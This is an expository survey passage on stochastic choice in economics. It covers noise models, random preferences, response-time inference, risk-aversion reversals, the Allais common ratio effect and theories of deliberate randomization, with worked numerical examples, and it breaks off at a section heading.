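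Si applied the test to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the pooled choices better than differences in difficulty did. This weakens the case for difficulty when the evidence comes from averages over many people, though some comparisons may still be harder than others. Asking people which of two lotteries has the higher expected value gives more direct evidence, because their tastes cannot affect the right answer. If they make more errors on one pair than on another with the same difference in expected value, the first pair is harder to compare.

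Random choice is also an unreliable measure of how badly people choose. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: how random a person's choices are, how confident they are of having picked the better option, and how much they can expect to gain given what they know. The paper proves that the ranking of two situations on any two of these measures does not determine their ranking on the third.

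In an invented example, Ann and Ben regularly choose between two insurance plans. The better plan saves €10 in 80 per cent of cases and €1,000 in the rest. Ann can tell which plan is better only when €10 is at stake, and Ben only when €1,000 is at stake. Otherwise, they guess. Ann picks the better plan 90 per cent of the time but loses an average of €100 per choice, while Ben picks it only 60 per cent of the time but loses an average of €4. Ann's choices are less random than Ben's and she has good reason to be more confident, but she does much worse.

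Chambers and colleagues also give conditions under which the measures agree. For example, confidence tracks expected gains in the typical perception experiment because every correct answer earns the same reward and every mistake costs the same, which is seldom true of economic choices.

### Inferring preferences from choices and response times

Without some restriction on the noise, an analyst cannot infer even which option a person prefers from how often they choose each one. Suppose someone chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time, perceiving a utility gap of +1 in favour of x on those occasions and −3 on the others. The average perceived gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so if the errors average zero, y has the higher true utility. An analyst can explain any split this way by assuming that the rarer errors are large enough. If errors are assumed to be symmetric around the true gap, this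 explanation is ruled out, and the option chosen more often has the higher true utility.

Symmetry can fail in ordinary models. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer consider a choice between €1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of €20. The person's utility for an amount m is m^α, and on each occasion α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. They take the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time, yet its average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure €1. But this average depends on how the utilities are scaled. If they are rescaled so that the lottery always has a utility of 1, instead of the sure €1, the person's choices stay the same, but the sure €1 becomes better on average by about 0.91.

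Response times provide information about the size of the perceived gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a person answers faster when the gap they perceive on that occasion is larger, whichever option it favours. They do not need to know how much faster. Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that the person makes within time t. If

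F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F_x(t) for every t,

then x has at least as high a utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading: within any time limit, the person is at least as likely to have chosen x as to have chosen y.

The proof converts times into gaps. Choices of x within time t are the occasions when the perceived gap is at least some size v in favour of x, and choices of y within the same time are those when it is at least v in favour of y. The condition therefore means that gaps of size v or more favour x at least as often as y, for every v. The average gap is

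∫ [P(gap ≥ v) − P(gap ≤ −v)] dv,

with v running from zero to infinity. No part of this integral is negative, so the average gap cannot be negative either.

In the example with gaps of +1 and −3, the person would choose y much faster than x, so the condition would fail. With a 70/30 split, y choices can be only somewhat faster than x choices. If the person makes half of their y choices within one second, they must make at least 21 per cent of their x choices within that second. With a 50/50 split, y choices must be no faster than x choices at any point.

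The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it sometimes gives no answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always identifies the right preference if the noise is symmetric, as under the Boltzmann rule, or if the choices come from a drift-diffusion process with fixed or falling thresholds. In standard models, this result still holds when response times also vary for unrelated reasons, such as a slow key press. But the method could fail if people take longer to read about one option, or if they sometimes choose it by a quick rule of thumb. It also requires the errors to average zero. Under noisy coding, the errors favour the safe option, and response times that follow the biased impressions would confirm the wrong preference.

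Response times can also help predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose a person usually chooses x over z and y over z. If they choose x over z quickly but y over z slowly, they probably prefer x to y. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani make this precise for symmetric noise. For each pair, they find the time by which the person has chosen the preferred option on half of all occasions. The perceived gap in value exceeds the true gap on half of all occasions, so this time corresponds to the true gap, and a shorter time means a stronger preference.

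They tested the method on two existing sets of lottery choices, one from 60 people who faced each pair 48 times and the other from 30 people who faced each pair 20 times. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of new choices in the first set and 72 per cent in the second. Standard models, which fit a particular utility function and noise distribution to the choices alone, predicted at most 60 and 59 per cent.

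The advantage disappeared when they predicted how often a person would choose each option, which requires the stronger Fechner assumption that the noise is the same for every pair. These predictions missed by an average of 21 percentage points in the first data set and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model. The best standard model for the first data set assumed fixed utilities with added errors, while the best for the second assumed that a person's attitude to risk varied from choice to choice.

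## Preferences that change from one choice to the next

Unlike the Fechner model, in which a person judges fixed values with error, the random preference model assumes that the values themselves change from one choice to the next and that the person judges them exactly. Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak discussed models of this kind for lotteries in 1963, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed the idea in 1995. In 2006 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out which choice frequencies are possible under random expected utility, the case in which every preference ordering the person might have follows expected utility.

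In practice, analysts usually let a single number vary. A common choice is the parameter ω in the utility function

u(m) = m^(1−ω)/(1−ω),

with u(m) = ln m when ω = 1. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. A person with ω = 0 cares only about average winnings, ω = ½ gives the same preferences as the square-root utility used earlier, and higher values mean more caution. Someone choosing between €8 for certain (S) and an even chance of €20 (R) is indifferent at ω ≈ 0.24, and chooses S whenever their ω is above that.

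Each draw of preferences determines every choice the person makes while it lasts. Someone who turns down €8 in favour of R must, under the same draw, also turn down €7. If they draw new preferences for each question, they might refuse €8 and then accept €7. Even then, they must choose R over €7 at least as often as they choose R over €8.

The theory does not explain why preferences fluctuate. Obvious candidates are mood and whatever happens to come to mind, such as a recent loss or something the person would like to buy with €20. Tiredness could also make someone more cautious late in a session. People switch within minutes, which a passing thought can explain but a mood that lasts all afternoon cannot.

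### Dominated options and the York experiment

Nobody who likes money chooses the dominated lottery R over R+ under the random preference model, but people often do under the Fechner model because the two lotteries differ so little in utility.

Loomes and Sugden tested these predictions at the University of York, in the experiment with the 18.4 per cent switching rate reported earlier. Besides the 40 ordinary pairs, the 92 students chose twice from each of five pairs in which one lottery dominated the other. They chose the dominated lottery in 13 of these 920 choices, or 1.4 per cent.

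The Fechner model has trouble explaining both figures at once, as a rough calculation shows. If people take their less favoured option equally often on every ordinary question, a switching rate of 18.4 per cent means that they take it about 10 per cent of the time. If the dominated lotteries had been worse by a typical utility gap, the students would have chosen them about 94 times instead of 13. Under the Boltzmann rule, the gap would have to be about twice the typical size to reduce the number to 13, and dominance does not guarantee a large gap. This objection applies to the version with the same noise for every pair. If obvious comparisons have less noise, as in the more flexible model of the previous section, people can switch often on ordinary questions and still almost never choose a dominated lottery.

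The random preference model errs in the other direction. A single dominated choice is enough to refute it, and there were 13.

Trembles can explain those 13 choices. If people answer at random on 2.8 per cent of questions, they pick the dominated lottery half of those times, or on 1.4 per cent of questions. But trembles cannot explain the rest of the data. In David Harless and Colin Camerer's 1994 model, each person has a fixed preference and departs from it with the same small probability on every question. If that probability were 1.4 per cent, people would switch on only 2.8 per cent of the repeated questions.

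Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden estimated various combinations on the York data in 2002. The best-fitting model combined random preferences, which produced most of the switching, with trembles, which produced the few dominated choices. Its preferences followed rank-dependent utility instead of expected utility, so the weight a person gives to a payoff depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the lottery's payoffs. For example, someone might give extra weight to a small chance of the top prize.

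Random preferences make a departure from expected utility easier to detect. Under random expected utility, cutting the chance of winning in both lotteries by the same factor must leave the choice frequencies unchanged. If they do change, an analyst who uses random preferences has to revise the theory of value. A Fechner model allows such a change, so an analyst using one can attribute it to noise.

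Other data have favoured other combinations. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people the same 100 questions twice and fitted a range of theories, each with Fechner errors added. For many of these people, generalizations of expected utility did not do clearly better than expected utility itself. Wilcox later used the Hey and Orme data to compare several noise models, including random preferences. His own proposal, contextual utility, keeps the Fechner error but divides each utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs on offer. It explained the choices at least as well as the other models did, and its advantage was greater in predicting new choices.

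### When more cautious people gamble more

Wilcox designed contextual utility to fix a fault in the usual Fechner models, in which a more risk-averse person can be more likely to take the riskier option. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the fault is much more general than his examples suggested. They begin with a choice between two options:

- The gamble pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, an average of $6.90.
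- The alternative pays $5 for certain.

With constant relative risk aversion, a person prefers the gamble if ω is below about 0.19 and the $5 if ω is above that. So a more risk-averse person should be less likely to take the gamble. The table gives the probability of taking it under two models. In the middle column, ω is fixed and the noise comes from the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. In the right-hand column, ω varies around the stated value, following a logistic distribution (a symmetric bell curve), and the person takes the gamble whenever ω is below 0.19.

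| Typical ω | Fixed preferences, logit errors | Varying ω, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 44% | below 0.1% |

With logit errors, the person with ω = 2 gambles more often than the person with ω = 0.75, and the person with ω = 5 gambles nearly half the time. This happens because the gamble, which is ahead by 1.9 units of utility at ω = 0, is behind by 1.27 at ω = 0.75 but by only 0.70 at ω = 2. The gap shrinks because of the formula for u(m), not because the most cautious people care less about the difference. As ω rises, the formula squeezes the utilities of all amounts above $1 towards zero. At ω = 0, $60 is worth 59 units more than $1, but at ω = 2 it is worth less than one unit more. The errors stay the same size, so they largely override the preferences of anyone very risk averse.

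This model is difficult to fit for two reasons. Someone who gambles 33 per cent of the time could have an ω of either 2 or about 0.32. And no value of ω fits someone who gambles 10 per cent of the time, because with β = 1 the probability of gambling never falls below about 22 per cent.

Changing the unit of money makes the problem worse. Counting in cents multiplies each utility gap by 100^(1−ω), which is 100 at ω = 0, about 3.2 at ω = 0.75 and 0.01 at ω = 2. If β stays at 1, the three people take the gamble 100, 2 and 49.8 per cent of the time. The analyst could compensate by adjusting β, but would need a different adjustment for each person. Real increases in the stakes have the same effect. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as all payoffs grow in proportion, the value of ω at which the probability of taking the gamble starts to rise moves down towards the point of indifference, which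 is 0.19 here.

They also prove that the problem arises for every pair of lotteries that can be ordered by risk aversion in this way, for any distribution of independent and identically distributed errors. Beyond some level of ω, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery increases with ω.

Varying ω avoids the problem. If a disturbance to ω leads a less cautious person to choose the $5, the same disturbance gives a more cautious person an even higher ω, so they also choose the $5. The set of disturbances that lead to the gamble therefore cannot grow as caution increases.

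The limited relevant data suggest that people behave more like the right-hand column. Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, measured people's risk aversion in one task and then offered them ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery with the same expected return. Of the risk-averse people, 76 per cent chose the safer lottery at least seven times out of ten, as did 96 per cent of the very risk-averse. An error model can also produce this pattern, provided the very risk-averse people are not past the turning point.

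### Two estimates from the same people

Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to an existing experiment in which 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices between lotteries paying between 50 and 4,500 kroner. A few questions offered two different sure amounts. Without a tremble, the model with varying ω could not account for anyone mistakenly choosing the smaller one, so Apesteguia and Ballester added a tremble to both models.

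| People included | Estimated ω, fixed preferences with errors | Estimated ω, varying preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 0.661 | 0.752 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.031 | 1.231 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.465 | 1.869 |
| Most risk-averse fifth, noise setting taken from all 253 | 0.712 | 1.915 |

The difference for the whole group is 0.091, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.134. In money terms, a person with ω = 0.661 would swap an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner for about 1,040 kroner, and a person with ω = 0.752 would swap it for about 860. For the most cautious fifth, the corresponding amounts are about 173 and 109 kroner.

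In the last row, Apesteguia and Ballester kept the noise setting estimated for everybody and re-estimated only ω. The error model's estimate of ω for the most cautious fifth is then 0.712, barely above the average for the whole sample. Economists who estimate risk aversion person by person but assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy risk underestimating it for the most cautious people in the same way.

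Apesteguia and Ballester describe the lower estimates as biased. The comparison alone does not prove this, because nobody knows how risk-averse these 253 people really are. But the gap between the estimates is wider among cautious people, for whom the theory predicts that the error model will go wrong.

The same fault affects estimates of patience. Suppose someone receives $15,000 a year and must choose between an extra $20,000 in year 5 and an extra $21,000 in year 10. With logit errors, the chance of choosing the later payment rises with impatience once the person's discount rate exceeds 19 per cent a year. For the delays in the Danish experiment, however, this could happen only at rates of at least 425 per cent a year. The two models gave nearly the same estimates of the discount rate in that experiment, 27.4 and 26.5 per cent.

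### How much consistency to demand

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of logit errors on expected utility but think that Apesteguia and Ballester ask for too much. A more cautious person doesn't always have a stronger preference for the safer lottery. In one of their examples, two lotteries share a worst payoff of 4, and the riskier one replaces a payoff of 10 with an even chance of 9 or 12. A person with ω = 4.91 is indifferent between them, and anyone more cautious prefers the safer lottery. But an extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst payoff, which is the same in both, so the preference for the safer lottery is strongest at some intermediate level of caution.

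If people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference, the extremely cautious person should choose less consistently here than a moderately cautious one. Keffert and Schweizer see no reason to reject a model for predicting this. They would require the probability of the safer choice to rise with risk aversion only for pairs of lotteries where the strength of preference also rises. They measure this strength as the amount of money that must be added to every payoff of the worse lottery to make it as good as the better one.

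The logit model still fails this weaker requirement in the $5 example. Keffert and Schweizer prove that when one option is a sure amount, the money measure always moves in one direction as risk aversion rises, so the choice probabilities should as well. They keep the idea of an error added to a fixed preference, but propose adding it to the money measure instead of to expected utility. In the $5 example, the person with ω = 0.75 would need an extra $2.31 on each payoff of the gamble to accept it, and the person with ω = 2 would need $3.54. With β = 1 per dollar, the people with ω = 0, 0.75 and 2 then gamble 87, 9 and 3 per cent of the time.

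A seemingly similar repair, which adds the error to each lottery's certainty equivalent (the sure amount the person considers just as good), works less well. It gives sensible results whenever one option is a sure amount. For choices between two risky lotteries, it passes Keffert and Schweizer's test only if people have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to a gamble does not change when all its payoffs rise by the same amount. With constant relative risk aversion, it fails on 36 of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment. Contextual utility also fails the test, for instance on a choice between a lottery with equal chances of paying 2, 3, 8 or 10 and one with an even chance of paying 4 or 7.

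Keffert and Schweizer also estimated ω separately for each of the 253 Danes. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, logit errors on expected utility compressed the estimates into a narrow range. When they also estimated each person's noise, most of the logit estimates agreed with those from varying preferences and from their own model. This supports what Levon Barseghyan and colleagues had suggested earlier, that letting the noise differ between people removes much of the problem.

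Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, study a broad class of models that includes logit and probit and lets the noise depend on the menu. They show that, however the analyst sets the noise for each of two people, the more risk-averse person must sometimes choose a riskier lottery more often than the other does if and only if the ratio of the curvatures of their utility functions is unbounded. The constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion families both meet this condition, so their reversals come from the utility functions and not only from a poor choice of errors.

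The random preference model has a drawback too, because it uses only a person's ranking of the options and ignores how strongly they prefer one. If the riskier of the two lotteries with a worst payoff of 4 had a slightly higher worst payoff, an extremely cautious person would rank it just above the other. Under the model, that person would go from almost never choosing it to almost always choosing it. An error model would keep the choice near 50/50 in both cases, which seems more plausible for someone who barely cares about the difference. Keffert and Schweizer suggest that experiments with such pairs could distinguish the two kinds of model.

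### Noise and the Allais paradox

The noise model can also determine whether a set of choices counts against expected utility at all. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that people find natural and that expected utility forbids. One version, the common ratio effect, appears in two questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979:

- A pays 3,000 for certain, and B pays 4,000 with probability 0.8.
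- C pays 3,000 with probability 0.25, and D pays 4,000 with probability 0.2.

Option A is a certain 3,000 and B is an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. C and D offer the same prizes with the chances of winning divided by four. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, expected utility theory says a person prefers A to B when u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for preferring C to D, so anyone who prefers A should prefer C. Yet 80 per cent of people chose A and 65 per cent chose D.

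When choice is random, expected utility does not give a single prediction for these frequencies. Under random expected utility, every utility function that favours A also favours C, and vice versa, so the two must be chosen equally often. Gul and Pesendorfer call this property linearity, and it is the main axiom behind their model. A constant tremble leaves the two frequencies equal because it affects both questions in the same way.

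Under the Fechner model, the frequencies should differ. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the utility gap by four, while the errors stay the same size. If a person following the Boltzmann rule chooses A 80 per cent of the time, β times the utility gap between A and B is ln 4, or about 1.39. For C and D it is a quarter of that, about 0.35, so the person chooses C only 59 per cent of the time. The person chooses the safer option 21 percentage points less often, even though their underlying values follow expected utility exactly. Loomes pointed this out in 2005.

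Echenique and Tserenjigmid doubt that the Fechner version should be called expected utility. When each lottery has its own independent error, the values that the person acts on almost never fit any expected utility function. An analyst who starts from this model has therefore given up a central part of the theory before testing it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider random expected utility the more natural counterpart, and any difference between the two frequencies violates that model.

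They recommend that researchers who don't want to commit to either model test only whether the majority choice changes. Under the Fechner model, a smaller gap in value between the options moves the choice frequency closer to 50 per cent but never past it, so a person who chooses A more than half the time must also choose C more than half the time. T. Parker Ballinger and Wilcox had already defined the common ratio effect as a change in the majority choice in 1997, but they warned that such a change is conclusive only under further assumptions about the noise.

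Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues considered a much more permissive standard in 2024. Under it, some people prefer A and C while the rest prefer B and D, and everyone chooses the option they prefer at least half the time, with error rates that may differ between the questions. Kahneman and Tversky's results meet this standard. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A and C, and always choose A but choose C only half the time, while the other 30 per cent always choose D but pick A by mistake a third of the time. Then 80 per cent choose A and 35 per cent choose C. Only a fall of more than 50 percentage points in the safer option's share would violate the standard.

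| Choose A | Choose C | Frequencies must match | Majority must match | Permissive standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 80% | 59% | Violation | Consistent | Consistent |
| 80% | 35% | Violation | Violation | Consistent |
| 90% | 30% | Violation | Violation | Violation |

A standard this permissive would miss most real violations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of someone who departs substantially from expected utility by distorting probabilities, then added random errors. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the permissive standard rejected expected utility 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

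They then applied the tests to 143 published experiments. In 79 per cent of them, people chose the safer option more often in the first question than in the second. The majority choice changed in the direction of the common ratio effect in 41 per cent and in the opposite direction in 7 per cent. On this evidence, Fechner noise could explain much of what earlier researchers counted as the Allais paradox, but a substantial part needs another explanation.

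That conclusion needs some care, because the majority test applies to one person's choices, but many of the data pool different people. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer A and choose it 90 per cent of the time, while the other 40 strongly prefer B and choose A only 1 per cent of the time. All of them have expected utility preferences with logit errors. Together they choose A about 54 per cent of the time. When the chances of winning fall to a quarter of their original values, the two groups choose C 63 and 24 per cent of the time, or about 48 per cent together. The majority choice has changed even though nobody has violated expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that pooled data are useful only to the extent that the people in them share preferences.

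McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the noise by asking for valuations instead of choices. People stated what sure amount was as good to them as B, and what amount, if paid with C's probability, was as good to them as D. Under expected utility without noise, the two amounts are equal. On average, the valuations showed no systematic common ratio effect.

Errors can also distort average valuations, because utility is not proportional to money. Take a person with square-root utility and a lottery that pays 30 with probability 0.8, which is worth 19.2 to them. If an error raises or lowers the lottery's utility by 1 with equal probability, their average valuation is 20.2. If the chances of winning are cut to 40 per cent of what they were and the errors stay the same size, the average becomes 25.45. The person seems to show the common ratio effect even though they follow expected utility.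 The distortion in this example could not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect, because it creates one. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with other error sizes and degrees of risk aversion, expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations. Comparing which valuation is higher more often, instead of comparing averages, removes the distortion only under restrictions on how the errors in the two tasks are related.

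The two sides also used different questions. The majority test shows the common ratio effect in 10 per cent of cases in the data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, and its reverse in another 10 per cent. Earlier experimenters had mostly picked questions in which the sure amount was between 75 and 100 per cent of the lottery's expected value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who distorts probabilities but chooses without noise, and tried 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. The simulated person switched from the safer to the riskier option in only 383 of them (10.5 per cent), and in all 383 the sure amount was within 20 per cent of the lottery's expected value.

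## Theories in which people prefer to randomize

Someone who makes the Allais choices departs from expected utility, and a person who does that may also have a reason to choose at random. Expected utility itself gives no such reason. If a person takes lottery p with probability λ and lottery q otherwise, the value of this plan is

U(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q).

This average never exceeds the value of the better lottery. For the person with square-root utility, a fair coin toss between a sure €8 (S) and an even chance of €20 (R) is worth 2.53, less than the 2.83 from always taking S. If the two lotteries were equally good, tossing the coin would make no difference.

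Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, dropped the assumption that people value a mixture of lotteries at the average of the lotteries' values. He considered people with convex preferences, who like a mixture of two equally good lotteries at least as much as either one. If they like some mixture strictly more than both of its parts, they do best by choosing at random, even though their preferences never change and they make no mistakes.

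Rank-dependent utility can produce such preferences. Imagine an optimist with square-root utility for money who treats every probability as if it were its square root, so that a ¼ chance of a prize feels like ½. This person values S at 2.83 and R at √½ × 4.47, or 3.16. A fair coin toss between them gives a ¾ chance of at least €8 and a ¼ chance of €20. The optimist values it at

√¾ × 2.83 + √¼ × (4.47 − 2.83) ≈ 3.27,

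which is more than either lottery alone. The mixture keeps some chance of the top prize, which the optimist exaggerates, and halves the risk of getting nothing. In the usual version of rank-dependent utility, people exaggerate only small probabilities, so they gain from mixing only in some choices. A pessimist who underrates the chances of good payoffs dislikes mixing.

### Choosing the best mixture

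Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned Machina's idea into the general model introduced earlier, in which a person randomizes to get the lottery they rank highest. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and must always put a lottery above any other that the lottery dominates. The person randomizes only to get better final odds, not because they like randomness itself.

An observer can test this without knowing the ranking. The choice probabilities for each menu determine the overall lottery that the person ends up with. Suppose there are two menus, and the person could also have created the second menu's overall lottery from the first menu. Then they must like the first menu's lottery at least as much as the second's, which they must like at least as much as anything available in the second menu. So nothing in the second menu may dominate the first menu's lottery, and the same goes for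 longer chains of menus. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choices fit the model if and only if they pass this test. Many patterns of choice pass, so the general model predicts little without further assumptions about the ranking.

### Caution and the Allais choices

In the cautious version of the model, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suppose that the person is unsure how to value lotteries and has a set of utility functions. The person works out a lottery's certainty equivalent under each function and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. The cautious person therefore considers all the functions at once, while someone with random preferences acts on one at a time.

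Kahneman and Tversky's two questions, A or B and C or D, illustrate this. Suppose the person has two utility functions, u and v. Under u, each unit of money adds two units of utility up to 500 and one above that. Under v, each unit of money adds one unit of utility up to 3,000 and half a unit above that.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under u | Certainty equivalent under v | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
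| A: 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 3,100 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| C: 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 437.50 | 750 | 437.50 |
| D: 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 450 | 700 | 450 |

Someone who used only u would choose B and D, and someone who used only v would choose A and C. Both follow expected utility. The cautious person chooses A and D, as most people do. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of B but not of A.

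The same caution gives this person a reason to mix. Suppose they can choose between B and a 95 per cent chance of 3,000, which is worth 2,825 under u and 2,850 under v. Taking B one time in 13 raises the value under u and lowers the value under v, making both about 2,846. That is better than always taking B (2,800) or never taking it (2,825).

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if a cautious person's set of utility functions is finite, that person strictly gains from mixing in some choices if and only if they favour certainty in others, as in the Allais paradox. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who switched answers more were also more prone to Allais choices. But under Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which fits the cautious model with infinitely many utility functions, people can make the Allais choices without ever gaining from a mixture.

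### Hedging and regularity

For a simpler example of how hedging affects choice frequencies, suppose a person scores each option on two criteria and values a mixture at the lower of its two average scores. The options are x = (10, 2), y = (3, 10) and w = (6, 6).

If only x and w are available, choosing x with any positive probability pulls the second average below 6, so the person always takes w. If y is also available and the person chooses x with probability λ and y otherwise, the average scores are 3 + 7λ and 10 − 8λ. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at λ = 7/15, where both are about 6.27.

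| Menu | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x and w | Always w | 6 |
| y and w | Always w | 6 |
| x, y and w | x with probability 7/15, y with probability 8/15 | 6.27 |

Adding y raises the probability of choosing x from 0 to 47 per cent. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can produce it. The person in the example never prefers x to w and wants x only as a hedge with y. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues construct money lotteries with the same property. In their example, a cautious person prefers a sure 3 to either of two lotteries, but when all three are available, chooses one lottery 36 per cent of the time, the other 64 per cent, and never the sure 3.

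The same thing happens with any two options whose best mixture beats both of them, if we add a third that is slightly worse than that mixture. The person ignores the third option as long as they can make the mixture. If one of the original two is removed, they nearly abandon the other for the third. Anyone who fits the model, has a continuous ranking and randomizes for a reason other than indifference must violate regularity somewhere. People who get a bonus for mixing itself, as in the entropy model of Fudenberg and colleagues, never violate it.

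Hedging can also produce choice frequencies that are impossible in a Fechner model with the same noise for every pair. Let x′ = (9.9, 1.9), which is slightly worse than x on both criteria. The person always takes x over x′, and takes y over x 53 per cent of the time. The Fechner model then implies that they take y over x′ at least as often as they take x over x′, which is always. But mixing y with x′ is nearly as good as mixing y with x, so a person who hedges still takes y over x′ only 53 per cent of the time. Random preferences can produce these three frequencies too, so the pattern is evidence against simple error models but doesn't favour deliberate randomization over random preferences.

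The model does not explain every violation of regularity. In many experiments, people choose p more often after the addition of an option that is clearly worse than p but not clearly worse than q. In the model, the best mixture never includes an option that another available option dominates, so adding a dominated option should not change choices unless the person is indifferent between several plans.

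### Other reasons to want a mixture

Nadja Dwenger and colleagues proposed that people randomize to limit regret. They assume that people regret a wrong choice less if chance played a part in it. In *Regret, responsibility, and randomization*, Heydari (2024) develops a related theory for options whose payoffs depend on something still unknown. Someone who must book a beach holiday or a city break before knowing the weather may feel less responsible for a wet week at the beach if they chose by flipping a coin.

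People may also randomize to be fair. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to simply choosing a child. In an experiment by Philipp Kircher and colleagues, people could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, have each person receive €5, or choose a lottery between these two outcomes. About a third chose the lottery.

People may also like variety. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, mention diversifying and staying engaged in a repetitive task as possible motives, but they favour an explanation based on attention, in which people sometimes look at the top prize and sometimes at the chance of getting nothing. This may not be deliberate randomization. If people's attention shifts and they then choose what looks best, the random preference model describes them just as well, and they need not want a mixture.

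Only some of these motives fit the general model. The parent's motive fits because wanting each child to have an even chance is a preference about the final odds, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem extends from money to other outcomes. A person who wants to be able to blame a coin cares about how the outcome is decided. They may see no benefit in a single lottery with the same odds, because they would have to choose that lottery themselves. A taste for variety gives people a reason to switch when several of their choices will be carried out, but much less reason when only one will.

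### From a preferred mixture to inconsistent answers

A preference for mixtures can explain inconsistent answers only with further assumptions. The general model assumes that people care only about the final odds, however those arise, which is doubtful. Agranov and Ortoleva cite an experiment in which Kfir Eliaz and Guillaume Fréchette gave people a lottery that paid out in only one state of the world. Many paid to have it pay out in more states, although this left the overall odds unchanged. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) offered people the mixtures they had made earlier, now as single lotteries, alongside one of the original lotteries. Someone who had built the best available mixture should keep it, but in the main version of the experiment people did so, even approximately, in fewer than 15 per cent of cases. Either most of them had not wanted the mixture for its odds, or they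 valued the same odds differently when they came as one lottery.

A person must also carry out the plan after the random draw. Suppose the person with options x, y and w makes a mental draw and it comes up x. If they now judge the options afresh, x is worth 2 and w is worth 6, so they would rather take w. To follow the plan, they have to keep valuing x as part of a hedge, even though the other part can no longer happen. An expected-utility maximizer never faces this problem, because they only mix options that they would be content to receive.

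The theory's predictions about repeated questions depend on whether people know that a question will recur. Suppose the menu holds only x and y, and the person does not expect to see it again. They cannot plan to choose x now and y later, so they can get the mixture only by randomizing mentally within this one choice. If they do this every time they face the question, two of their answers will differ about half the time. If they cannot or do not randomize this way, they will choose y every time, because y alone is worth 3 and x alone is worth 2. Inconsistent answers to unannounced repeats are therefore evidence of deliberate randomization only if people randomize within a single choice.

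If the person is told that the question will come twice and that one answer, picked at random, will count, they can choose each option once. This plan is worth 6, needs no mental draw and always produces a switch. They can also make a separate draw each time, which is worth 6.27 and produces a switch about half the time, or make one draw and give the same answer twice, which is also worth 6.27 but never produces a switch. All three plans come from the same preference, so a switching rate alone is weak evidence of how much someone wants to mix. Comparing a person's answers with the mixture they choose when asked for one directly is more informative, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the two match.

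Theories of deliberate randomization must also specify which choices people plan together. In most experiments, one answer from the whole session counts for payment, so the final odds depend on the answers to every question. Someone who cared only about those odds would hedge across different questions too, perhaps giving a bold answer to one and a cautious answer to another. To predict the answers to each question separately, a theorist has to assume that people consider each question on its own. But to explain switching by people who split their answers instead of making mental draws, the theorist must also assume that they combine the repeats of a question into one plan. This second assumption is plausible when the repeats come in a row and the experimenter has announced them, but much less plausible when dozens of other questions separate them and nobody has said that they will return.

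Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that the foresight their model assumes may be only partly realistic. One response is to read Machina's theory as describing how often people choose each option, without any claim about their intentions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues distinguish this reading from the claim that people vary their answers on purpose. On this reading, violations of regularity still count as evidence for the theory, but people's stated reasons do not.

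## Experiments on whether people randomize on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva ran an experiment that repeated questions in two ways: far apart, and three times in a row with the repeats announced. After dozens of other questions, people may not remember their first answer, so a different second answer could easily be an accident. An accident is less likely when the repeats are consecutive and announced. Most later studies of deliberate randomization either copy or criticize this experiment.

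### Announced repeats and a coin for a fee

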